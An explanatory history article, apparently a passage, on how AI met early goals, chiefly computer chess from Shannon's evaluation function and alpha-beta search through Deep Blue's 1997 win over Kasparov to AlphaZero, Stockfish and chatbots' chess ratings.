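# Chess, Image Classification and the Turing Test: How Three Early Goals of AI Were Met

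## What did early AI researchers hope for, and how far had they got by 1990?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people use their intelligence for, such as understanding language, recognising objects, learning and solving problems. Researchers have pursued it under that name since the mid-1950s. Three of their early goals were to build a computer that beats the world chess champion, a program that names what is in a photograph, such as a cat, and a machine that passes for a person in written conversation. No computer could do any of these things in 1990, but all three are now routine.

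### The hopes of the 1950s and 1960s

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application of August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth for two months. They conjectured that any feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a single summer. They suspected that the computers of the day were too slow and too small, but they mainly blamed "our inability to write programs taking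 full advantage of what we have". The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

In 1950 Shannon argued that chess was a good first problem because its rules fix the allowed moves and what counts as winning, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and a match against a person gives a clear measure of how good the machine is.

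Simon and Newell (1958) set a date for the chess goal in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The two had been writing programs that imitated human reasoning, and Simon delivered the text at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He predicted that within ten years, by late 1967, a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also have proved an important new theorem and written music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *1957*, 2020).

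Simon admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One, by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, had learned to tell pictures of the letter O from pictures of the letter A. Another was his and Newell's own Logic Theorist, which found proofs in mathematical logic; Oregon State University's *A Brief History of AI* credits it with proving 38 of the first 52 theorems in a famous textbook. On chess, Simon said only that several computers knew the rudiments. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built the strongest chess computer of the 1980s, wrote in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that programmers could not get a machine to follow the rules of chess until 1958, which would be after Simon forecast a computer champion.

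The best-known early plan for machine vision came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo dated 7 July, Seymour Papert (1966) divided the work among eleven named people. He wanted programs that would split a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". Further programs would describe the shape and surface of each region, and a last stage would name the objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary. The July target was a scene of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August the group would go on to harder objects, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

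Papert hoped that the summer project would build "a significant part of a visual system", and he chose the task partly because it could be divided into parts that people could work on alone. This was a more careful aim than in the common retelling, where a professor thinks students can solve vision in a summer. Even so, the schedule called for the system to name a cup in about eight weeks. Leslie Lamport, one of the eleven participants and later a very prominent computer scientist, described his share of the programming in a memo, *Summer Vision Programs*. He has since written that he does not remember the memo and considers it of no technical interest.

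### The Lighthill report and the funding cuts

These plans cost more than the Rockefeller grant could have covered. From 1962, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the main American funder of AI research. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC, the ARPA-funded computing project at MIT that housed Papert's group, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

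Before funding more AI research, Britain's Science Research Council asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, for his opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. It was published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with replies from four other scientists. Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" when its workers entered it around 1950 or 1960. Scientists he respected were still writing to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000, and he suggested checking such forecasts against how earlier ones had turned out.

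His survey also covers progress on the three goals. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club, and masters beat them easily. Computers took a long time to tell apart everyday objects, even when the objects had very different shapes and the background was fairly clean, and reading handwriting looked "completely out of reach". The one real success in conversation was a program that Terry Winograd had written for his doctorate at MIT. A person could type orders to it about toy blocks on an imaginary table. The program stacked the blocks, queried orders that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired it but pointed out that even a large computer with very sophisticated software could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks.

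He blamed the disappointments above all on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A typical chess position allows about 38 moves, so the next two moves can be played in about 1,400 ways and the next four in about two million. He argued that programs got past this only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge of one narrow subject, which gave little hope for a general intelligence.

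McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work consisted of finding ways to reduce it. He also thought Lighthill had missed the point of the field, which was to study problem solving for its own sake, whether in people or machines. But he gave a good deal of ground. AI had been "only moderately successful", he wrote, and he regretted that some colleagues had published predictions with timetables. (He himself had £250 riding on chess programs doing better by 1978.)

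In the usual account, the Lighthill report set off an "AI winter", a collapse of money and interest that lasted through the rest of the 1970s. British funders did lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, Congress in 1973 barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use, which hurt the big laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), doubts that Lighthill had much to do with events outside Britain, and he shows that the field as a whole kept growing. The AI interest group of the main American computing society had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a loose measure, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh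 places the real winter later. Government money fed a new AI boom in the 1980s, which collapsed towards the end of the decade, so the field was in a slump in 1990.

### Pictures and conversation around 1990

In 1990 no program could sort everyday photographs by the animal in them. Telling cats from dogs was not a named benchmark in the 1990s. A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Vision researchers tested narrower tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and recognising faces, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, became one of the standard datasets of the decade. The formal cat-and-dog test dates from 2007. People in 1990 had noticed that computers could not tell a cat from a dog, but the field had not made this one of its goals.

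Reading digits and sorting animals are both jobs for a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several categories. A programmer can write the classifier's rules by hand, as Papert's group planned to do, stating for instance that a cylinder has a face with two straight parallel edges and two curved ones. Or the programmer can train the classifier on examples. The program receives many inputs with the right answers, and each time it gets one wrong, it adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. The programmer then tests it on examples it was not trained on, because a program could score perfectly on the training examples by storing them.

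A neural network is one kind of program that learns in this way. It consists of many simple connected units, each of which multiplies the numbers coming in by the strengths of its connections, adds them up and passes on a result. Training changes those strengths. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to sort inputs into two categories this way in 1958, as Aalto University's *Milestones and AI Cycles* recounts, though it could learn only fairly simple patterns. Minsky and Papert analysed its limits in a 1969 book, and interest faded for over a decade. In the 1980s a method for training networks with several layers of units revived interest. But around 1990 such networks were hard to train, needed more computing power than most researchers had, and often did worse on practical problems than simpler statistical methods.

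Programs were no better at conversation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in a written exchange. Forty years later, no program could sustain open conversation, in which the other person may change the subject at any moment. The programs that did converse were limited to a small world or a role. Winograd's could discuss only its world of blocks. PARRY, from 1972, imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and some psychiatrists took it for a human being. To get further by hand, programmers would have had to write down what people know about everything they might mention, and even specialists often cannot spell out what they know about their own subject. The programs that eventually managed open conversation are language models, which learn from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text and write by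 repeating that prediction.

### Chess around 1990

Computer chess was much further along. In January 1988 journalists in Paris asked Garry Kasparov, the Soviet world champion, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster (a holder of the game's highest title) before 2000. "No way," he said. Ten months later Deep Thought, a machine that graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had built, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California.

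Kasparov played Deep Thought in New York on 22 October 1989. The machine stayed in Pittsburgh and sent its moves over a telephone line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer* (1989). Kasparov won the first game in 52 moves. In the second, he took the computer's queen on move 18 and won in 37. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, suspected a bug. Hsu and colleagues later wrote that they had not expected to win. They were still disappointed by how the machine played, even though this experimental version could examine more than two million positions a second.

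How one-sided was the match to begin with? Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number from which anyone can calculate the expected score between two players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Players with equal ratings each expect half a point per game. Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) gave Deep Thought a rating of 2,551 and Kasparov 2,795, a gap of 244 points that gives the machine an expected score of about 20%. The true figure was probably lower. Deep Thought's rating came from the US federation and Kasparov's from the international list, and Deep Thought's builders put Kasparov's record at around 2,900 on the scale they used, which would reduce the machine's expected score to about 12%. On either figure, two straight losses were the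 most likely result. An average tournament player is rated about 1,500, so Deep Thought was already far stronger than nearly all chess players.

By 1990 several of the builders had moved to IBM and were designing a successor to Deep Thought, in the project that led to Deep Blue. They wanted it to examine more than a billion positions a second. Playing strength had risen with speed for years, and if that continued, the new machine would play about 800 points above Deep Thought. The rating formula gives the weaker player in such a match an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^2) = 1/101, or about 1%, which is equivalent to one win or two draws in a hundred games. Hsu and colleagues put the successor 500 points above Kasparov's record rating, which would give him an expected score of about 5%. They thought it might beat him as early as 1992. Kasparov granted that a billion positions a second might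 be enough to beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion and his next challenger.) He argued that the very best players could study a machine's particular weaknesses and prepare for them.

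## How did a computer beat the world chess champion?

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves using a method that Claude Shannon had described nearly half a century earlier. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first explained that the combinatorial explosion prevents any machine from working chess out to the end. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a game of 40 moves a side can unfold in about 10^120 ways. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

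The program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate who stands better. Shannon's tool for this was an evaluation function, a formula that scores a chess position without looking further ahead. In words, the one he offered as an illustration was:

score = (value of White's pieces − value of Black's) − 0.5 × (White's weak pawns − Black's) + 0.1 × (White's legal moves − Black's)

A king is worth 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts 0.5 and each legal move adds 0.1, weights that Shannon admitted were his own rough estimates. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more weak pawn than Black, and four more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = +1.9, or nearly two pawns in White's favour. The king's value exceeds that of everything else combined, so checkmate always decides the score.

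### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Game-tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies to choose the best move. The tree starts at the current position and has a branch for each legal move, which then splits into a branch for each reply. The program scores the positions where the branches stop, then works backwards using a rule called minimax. White wants a high score and Black a low one. When playing White, the program assumes that Black will answer each move with the reply that gives the lowest score, so it plays the move whose lowest score is highest.

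Shannon's example has three moves for White and three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. The scores below are invented, but they lead to the same three results as Shannon's.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Result if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +4 | −2 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

White should play A. Move C offers the best score in the table, +8, but White would get it only if Black blundered.

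Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The program goes through the table row by row. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. It then scores the first reply to B, which is −7. The other two replies cannot raise B's score, and B is already worse than A for White, so the program skips them. The first reply to C scores +2, so C could still be better than A. The second scores −6, which rules C out, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine.

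Alpha is the score White has already secured, here +1. Deeper trees need a second number, beta, the score Black can already hold White to. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives an example three plies deep (a ply is one turn by one player). Black has a reply that holds White to 5. The program starts on another reply and finds that White could answer it with a move worth 6. The program can skip White's other answers, because Black will not choose this reply. Marsland notes that programmers have known of such shortcuts since 1958 and that the idea may go back to John McCarthy's group at MIT.

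How much the program saves depends on the order in which it looks at the moves. If it had started the table with B and gone on to C and then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. If it had looked at A first and at Black's strongest reply first each time, it would have scored only five. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved the general formula in 1975. With W moves in every position and a search D plies deep, a perfectly ordered search scores

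W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

end positions, where the brackets mean that D/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. For the table, that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

A chess position has about 35 possible moves on average, according to Marsland. A full search four plies deep (two moves by each player) ends in 35^4 = 1,500,625 positions. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta examines 2 × 35^2 − 1 = 2,449 of them, about one in 600. At eight plies it examines about three million, twice as many as the full search does at four. So at best, alpha-beta doubles how far ahead a program can look in a given time.

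A program can't always identify the best move without searching, so it guesses which moves to try first. For example, it may start with captures and moves that have just refuted a similar line. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1995), by the programmers of a chess machine with many processors, reports that real programs order moves almost perfectly.

### Every move, or only the promising ones?

Shannon described two ways to use an evaluation function. His type A strategy, which he considered weak, examines every move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a millionth of a second each. The program would also stop at absurd points. If White captured a queen on the last move examined, the function would count White a queen ahead, even though Black was about to take White's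 queen in return.

Good human players examine few positions. Shannon cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked masters to think aloud while studying a position. One of them considered 44 positions before choosing a move. A program using Shannon's type B strategy would also search selectively, following captures, checks and threats until the position settled down and skipping moves that looked pointless.

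Early programmers mostly preferred type B, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. But it is hard to recognise a pointless move without examining it. Shannon warned that strong moves often look bad at first. For example, a player may leave a piece where the opponent can take it because the opponent would lose by doing so. If the program discards such a move near the start of the tree, later calculation cannot recover it. Marsland reviewed more than two decades of attempts, found these methods generally unreliable and advised programmers to avoid them. Alpha-beta avoids this risk because it skips only moves that it has proved irrelevant.

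David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had written programs that chose which moves to examine, but their 1973 program, Chess 4.0, examined them all. It won tournaments against other programs for years, and this approach, known as type A, became dominant as computers got faster.

Programmers did keep one half of type B. When the search reached its fixed depth, it continued with captures, and sometimes checks, until the position was quiet enough to score. This reduced a defect known as the horizon effect but did not eliminate it. In an example from Marsland, Black is bound to lose a queen but can delay the loss by sacrificing four pawns, one after another. The queen's capture then lies beyond the depth of the search, so the program scores the position as though giving up the pawns had saved the queen.

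### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Simon and Newell had predicted a computer world champion within ten years, and their deadline had passed the previous November. Levy thought McCarthy was also being unrealistic and offered to bet him £500. He recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year at the time.

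Donald Michie, who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, immediately took half the bet. Seymour Papert joined for £250 and wanted to allow only five years, but Levy refused because he thought this was unfair to Papert. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, added another £250, and Michie later doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250. In 1973 Levy wrote that a computer world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book", as quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap.

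Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978 against Slate and Atkin's Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe computer in Minneapolis. He knew that the program would see any trick a few moves deep and nothing beyond. He checked each of his moves for short-range dangers and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would appear only much later. He nearly lost the first game this way but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp, tactical chess to see what would happen, and "the program just killed me". He returned to his plan in the fifth game and won the match 3½–1½.

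Levy put the program at least 200 rating points below himself. The four losing bettors were wrong about the date, but the program could beat a master whenever he played carelessly, and it was far stronger than any from 1968. McCarthy sent a cheque and said he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win him the bet, and he was sorry that the progress had come from brute force, which means examining huge numbers of positions.

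Levy won a second bet, for $1,000, by beating the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, in 1984. In late 1989 he played Deep Thought, which had lost to Kasparov that October, and lost 4–0, as he had predicted.

### What speed bought

Between these two matches, engineers moved chess calculations onto special hardware. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, whose circuits examined about 160,000 positions a second. In 1983 it became the first machine to earn a US master's rating, at around 2,250. Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hitech, which ran at a similar speed but had more chess knowledge in its evaluation function. Its rating passed 2,400 in 1988.

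Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at the same university, built a move generator on a single chip. His first machine, ChipTest, examined 50,000 positions a second in 1986. Two years later, Deep Thought, rated 2,551, examined 700,000.

With alpha-beta search, looking two plies further ahead multiplies the work by about 35, so looking one ply further multiplies it by about the square root of 35, or roughly six. A machine six times as fast can therefore look one ply further ahead in the same time. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu charted ratings against depth. Belle's rating is about 1,200 when limited to four plies and about 2,200 at eight, and ratings continue to rise with depth for Hitech and Deep Thought.

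In 1990, Hsu's group expected that searching a billion positions a second would add 800 points to Deep Thought's strength. That speed was about 1,400 times Deep Thought's, enough to search four more plies, each worth about 200 points.

Hsu came to doubt that speed would be enough. Deep Thought could play like a grandmaster in a tournament, where it faced each opponent once. But in a long match, as Kasparov had argued, a grandmaster could study its weaknesses and exploit them. So when Hsu designed new chips at IBM, he treated speed as secondary to giving each chip every rule for judging a position that he could find in chess books, plus new rules for each known weakness in how computers played.

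### Inside Deep Blue

The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, 480 in all. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) explains how the search tree was divided among them. One processor searched the first few plies and handed the resulting positions to the other 29. Those searched a little further and passed their resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last four or five plies and the captures that followed. In three minutes, the usual time for a move, the machine searched every line to an average depth of about 12 plies.

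In the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second over all searches that lasted more than a minute. It searched about 100 million a second in positions full of captures and threats, and close to 200 million in quiet ones. Its highest sustained speed was 330 million. These figures, from the 2001 paper, are more exact than the 200 million given in most accounts and in Hsu's own slides.

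Each of the 480 chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so together they could have searched about a billion a second, the target of 1990. They fell short because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among chips. The program learns what it can skip from the first moves it examines, so chips assigned to later moves either wait for that result or do work that proves useless. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the machine got 8 to 12% of the benefit that 480 chips would give if they shared the work perfectly.

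The 12 plies were a minimum. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an American master, who had calculated the important lines much more deeply than the machine. The builders concluded that Deep Blue had to search some lines more deeply than others, and they chose those lines by how forced the moves were. A move counted as forced when it was much better than every alternative, such as the only way out of check. Each forced move gave the player who made it a fraction of a ply in credit. When one player's credit along a line reached two plies, the program used some of it to search deeper there. A single forced move seldom affected the depth of the search, but a run of them did, and human attackers win games with long runs of forced moves. In two test positions from the 1997 match, a smaller version of the machine, set to a nominal 12 plies, searched some lines to an estimated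 depth of nearly 40.

This restored much of what Shannon had wanted from type B. But Deep Blue first examined every move to a minimum depth, to guard against simple errors, and only then used its spare capacity on the promising lines. Its designers wrote in 2001 that discarding more moves might have improved the search significantly.

The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position and added up their values. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others depended on the rest of the position. For a rook, the chip checked whether pawns blocked its column, whose pawns they were, and whether enemy pieces guarded the far end. If the blocking pawn could clear the column by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open column. This rule proved critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Danger to the king counted for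 a lot while most of the pieces were on the board and for almost nothing near the end of the game.

People wrote nearly all of these rules and set nearly all of the weights by hand. A small exception was the weights for the pawns that shelter a king. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a backgammon program that had learned from its own games, checked these weights with a training method and found that the hand-set values were too low. The team raised them before the rematch.

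For the opening, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three colleagues compiled a book of about 4,000 positions with a reply to each. For positions not in the book, Deep Blue drew on 700,000 games between grandmasters. A move that strong players had chosen often, recently and with success got a bonus of up to half a pawn, and the program preferred it unless its search found a clearly better one. For the endgame, Deep Blue had databases of all positions with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns, and some with six, which recorded whether each position was lost. These databases made little difference against Kasparov, since only one game in 1997 came near to needing them.

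### Philadelphia, 1996

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in February 1996, in a six-game match in Philadelphia. This earlier version had 216 chips, evaluated positions using about 6,400 features, and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It won the first game in 37 moves. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Beats World Chess Champion* reported that no machine had previously beaten a world champion at the normal tournament pace of two hours for 40 moves. Kasparov used all but five minutes of his time, and Deep Blue used 70 minutes.

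Kasparov took the defeat as a warning, studied how the program played and aimed for its weaknesses. After four games the score was 2–2. Early in the fifth he offered a draw, but the IBM team refused and the machine lost. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, team member Joe Hoane called the refusal the only human error of the match. Kasparov won the sixth game too and took the match 4–2. As Hsu had feared, Kasparov had improved during the match while the machine had not.

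For the rematch, IBM more than doubled the number of chips. But doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 of a ply, and the team already considered the search good enough, so it spent most of the 15 months between the matches on the evaluation function. Benjamin played against the machine and pointed out its mistakes, and Hsu designed a new chip that could include the corrections. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes one setback, a bug found about three months before the match that made the search count a queen that was not on the board.

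### New York, 1997

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 and paid $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser. Kasparov had a record rating of 2,820, and most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. He won the first game comfortably.

In the second game, Kasparov chose an opening that led to a blocked position, with the pawns locked together, because computers were thought to handle such positions badly. Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces. Around move 36 it had the chance to win material with its queen, as he expected a computer to do. Instead it closed off his chances to counterattack, then moved a bishop to e4. Kasparov later wrote of "a very human sense of danger". He resigned eight moves after the bishop move.

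By the next day, chess players on the internet had found that Kasparov might have drawn the game by repeatedly checking Deep Blue's king. His team waited until he had had a glass of wine at lunch to tell him. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) treats the draw as certain, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn".

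After the third game, a draw, Kasparov suggested that a person might have been choosing some of the machine's moves. He argued that only the best players in the world would find the bishop move, and he could not see how a machine that found it could then miss an easy draw.

Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who watched the match in New York, thought the puzzle had an ordinary answer. Deep Blue first settled on the queen move, but as it searched deeper, the move's score dropped because Kasparov would get good play in return for the material. When the score of its best move fell by more than a set margin, the program could go well past its normal time. It spent about 15 minutes instead of three and found a move that kept its advantage without giving him that play. Its search went deep enough to find all of this but stopped a few plies short of the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed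 out that Kasparov had missed the draw too, so it cannot have been that easy to find.

Their explanation fits what the designers later published about the program, and it accounts for both the brilliant move and the blunder. But Kasparov had some reason for his doubts. IBM was his opponent, organised the match and paid the officials, and it would not show him the records of the machine's calculations.

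The fourth and fifth games were also drawn, and Kasparov missed at least one win in the fourth. With the score level, he played the sixth game with an opening he rarely used. On his seventh move he pushed a pawn that allowed Deep Blue to give up a knight for a decisive attack, and he resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said that he had known about the sacrifice but had not expected a computer to give up a piece without seeing a concrete gain. He had not accounted for Deep Blue's opening book, which already contained the move.

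Deep Blue had won 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match at tournament pace. At the press conference, Kasparov said he was ashamed of how he had played and again questioned the second game. When a reporter asked whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, he said that some things in the match were "well beyond my understanding". C. J. Tan, who led the IBM team, replied that the computer had received no human help during the games (Chandrasekaran 1997, *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer*, Washington Post). According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM maintained that people had stepped in only between games, to fix bugs, and that the rules allowed this. David Levy, by then an official of the computer chess association, told the Post that Deep Blue's win was "an amazing victory".

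Six games are too few to tell whether Deep Blue was now the better player. If two equal players draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in New York, each will win a six-game match about 39% of the time, and the other matches will be tied. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances.

To settle the question, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games that autumn, winner take all, with an independent organiser and with records of Deep Blue's earlier games for him to study. IBM declined and retired the machine. IBM published the complete logs in 2000, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*. The logs show the search depth, number of positions examined, score and expected line of play for each move. No evidence of human help during the games has emerged.

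## What became of computer chess after 1997, and how well do chatbots play?

Within ten years of Deep Blue's win, a program on an ordinary computer beat a world champion. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov in 2000, drew a match with the commercial program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with programs in 2003. Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006. He had better terms than Kasparov had in 1997, including a copy of the program to practise against, but he lost 4–2 without winning a game. In the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

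Deep Fritz ran on a machine with two standard processors and examined about 8 million positions a second, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average speed. Yet it searched 17 or 18 plies deep in the middle of a game, against Deep Blue's 12. Programmers had found safer ways to discard moves than the ones Marsland warned against in 1986. In one of these, null-move pruning, the program searches a position as though the player to move had passed. If that player still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program searches no further, because making a move is nearly always better than passing. The two depths are not quite comparable, since Deep Blue searched every line to a minimum depth and programs like Deep Fritz cut many lines short.

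In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10. That result corresponds to a rating of 2,898, higher than Kasparov's best, though the program played only ten games, none of them against a world-class player.

For a while, a person and a computer together played better than either alone. Kasparov promoted the idea, and in 1998 he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each with a computer beside him. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at judging which program to trust in each kind of position.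 As chess engines (the usual name for these programs) improved, people had less and less to correct, and by the late 2010s a player who overruled a top engine was more likely to choose a worse move than a better one.

The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen of Norway reached in 2014. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives the free program Stockfish a rating of 3,653 in March 2026, on a list that rates engines by their games against each other. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his best would have an expected score of about 1.2% against Stockfish, or one draw in about 40 games. This is only a rough figure because engines on the list do not play people, but nobody now doubts that Stockfish would win.

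### From hand-written rules to learned evaluation

Like Deep Blue, the best programs of 2006 still used evaluation functions that people had written. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero, whose programmers gave it the rules of chess but no piece values, opening book or human games. A neural network replaced the evaluation function. For any position, it produces a probability for each legal move, indicating how promising the move looks, and a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that predicts the result.

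AlphaZero also dropped alpha-beta. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, adds positions to the tree one at a time. At each branching point it follows the move with the highest total of

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through this position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant that controls how much it explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. It has tried move A 79 times, with an average result of 0.30, and the network gave A a probability of 0.6. It has tried move B 14 times, with an average of 0.20 and a probability of 0.3. A's total is 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.375, and B's is 0.20 + 0.3 × 10/15 = 0.40, so the search tries B next, although A has done better so far. When time runs out, the program plays the move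 it has tried most often.

This is close to Shannon's type B strategy, which early programmers could not make reliable. But AlphaZero learned for itself which moves look promising, and the second half of the formula makes the search return to moves it has explored less.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. After each game, training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search had preferred, and its predictions towards the actual result. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network could keep learning from it, and a better network in turn improved the search. The learning was fast because thousands of Google's specialised chips were playing the practice games, 44 million of them over a full run of nine hours. Popular accounts, such as Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, stress that AlphaZero needed only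 four hours to learn the game. In a match of 1,000 games that DeepMind reported a year later, AlphaZero won 155 against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest, equivalent to a lead of about 50 rating points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

Stockfish's volunteer developers adopted half of the idea in 2020, when they kept their alpha-beta search but added a small neural network to score the positions at the end of it. Yu Nasu had designed this kind of network for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a move changes the place of only one or two pieces, so the program can update the network's first layer with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating it. The developers trained the network on positions that Stockfish had already scored by looking ahead, so it learned to estimate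 those scores without looking ahead itself. This added about 100 rating points, and in 2023 the developers deleted the last of the hand-written evaluation.

Both programs still search. DeepMind also built a network that picks its move without looking ahead, and *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* rates it at 2,895. That is grandmaster strength, but hundreds of points below the engines that search. A network judges a position by what usually happened in similar ones. When the result depends on one exact series of captures, the program has to work through the captures to find it.

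### General chatbots at the board

A chess engine cannot make an illegal move because it chooses from a list of legal moves. A chatbot has no such list and runs on a large language model (LLM), which writes a chess move as it writes everything else, by predicting the next piece of text. The chatbot has to work out where the pieces are from a written description or from the moves so far. A chatbot that can run other software could run Stockfish, so tests of its own chess ability don't allow such tools.

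The best-known test is the Game Arena on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions. It opened in August 2025 with a three-day knockout among eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and, in the final, xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place.

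The knockout was mostly for show, since Google had announced in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that the real ranking would come from games among all the models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that each pair met more than 40 times. Kaggle estimated that o3 played like a person rated 1,686 and Grok 4 like one rated 1,395. Carlsen, who commented on the games, gave them much lower ratings, near 1,200 for o3 and around 800 for Grok, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI's o3 Sweeps Grok 4 to Win Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition*. ForkLog reports that he compared the models to a gifted child who has not learned how the pieces move.

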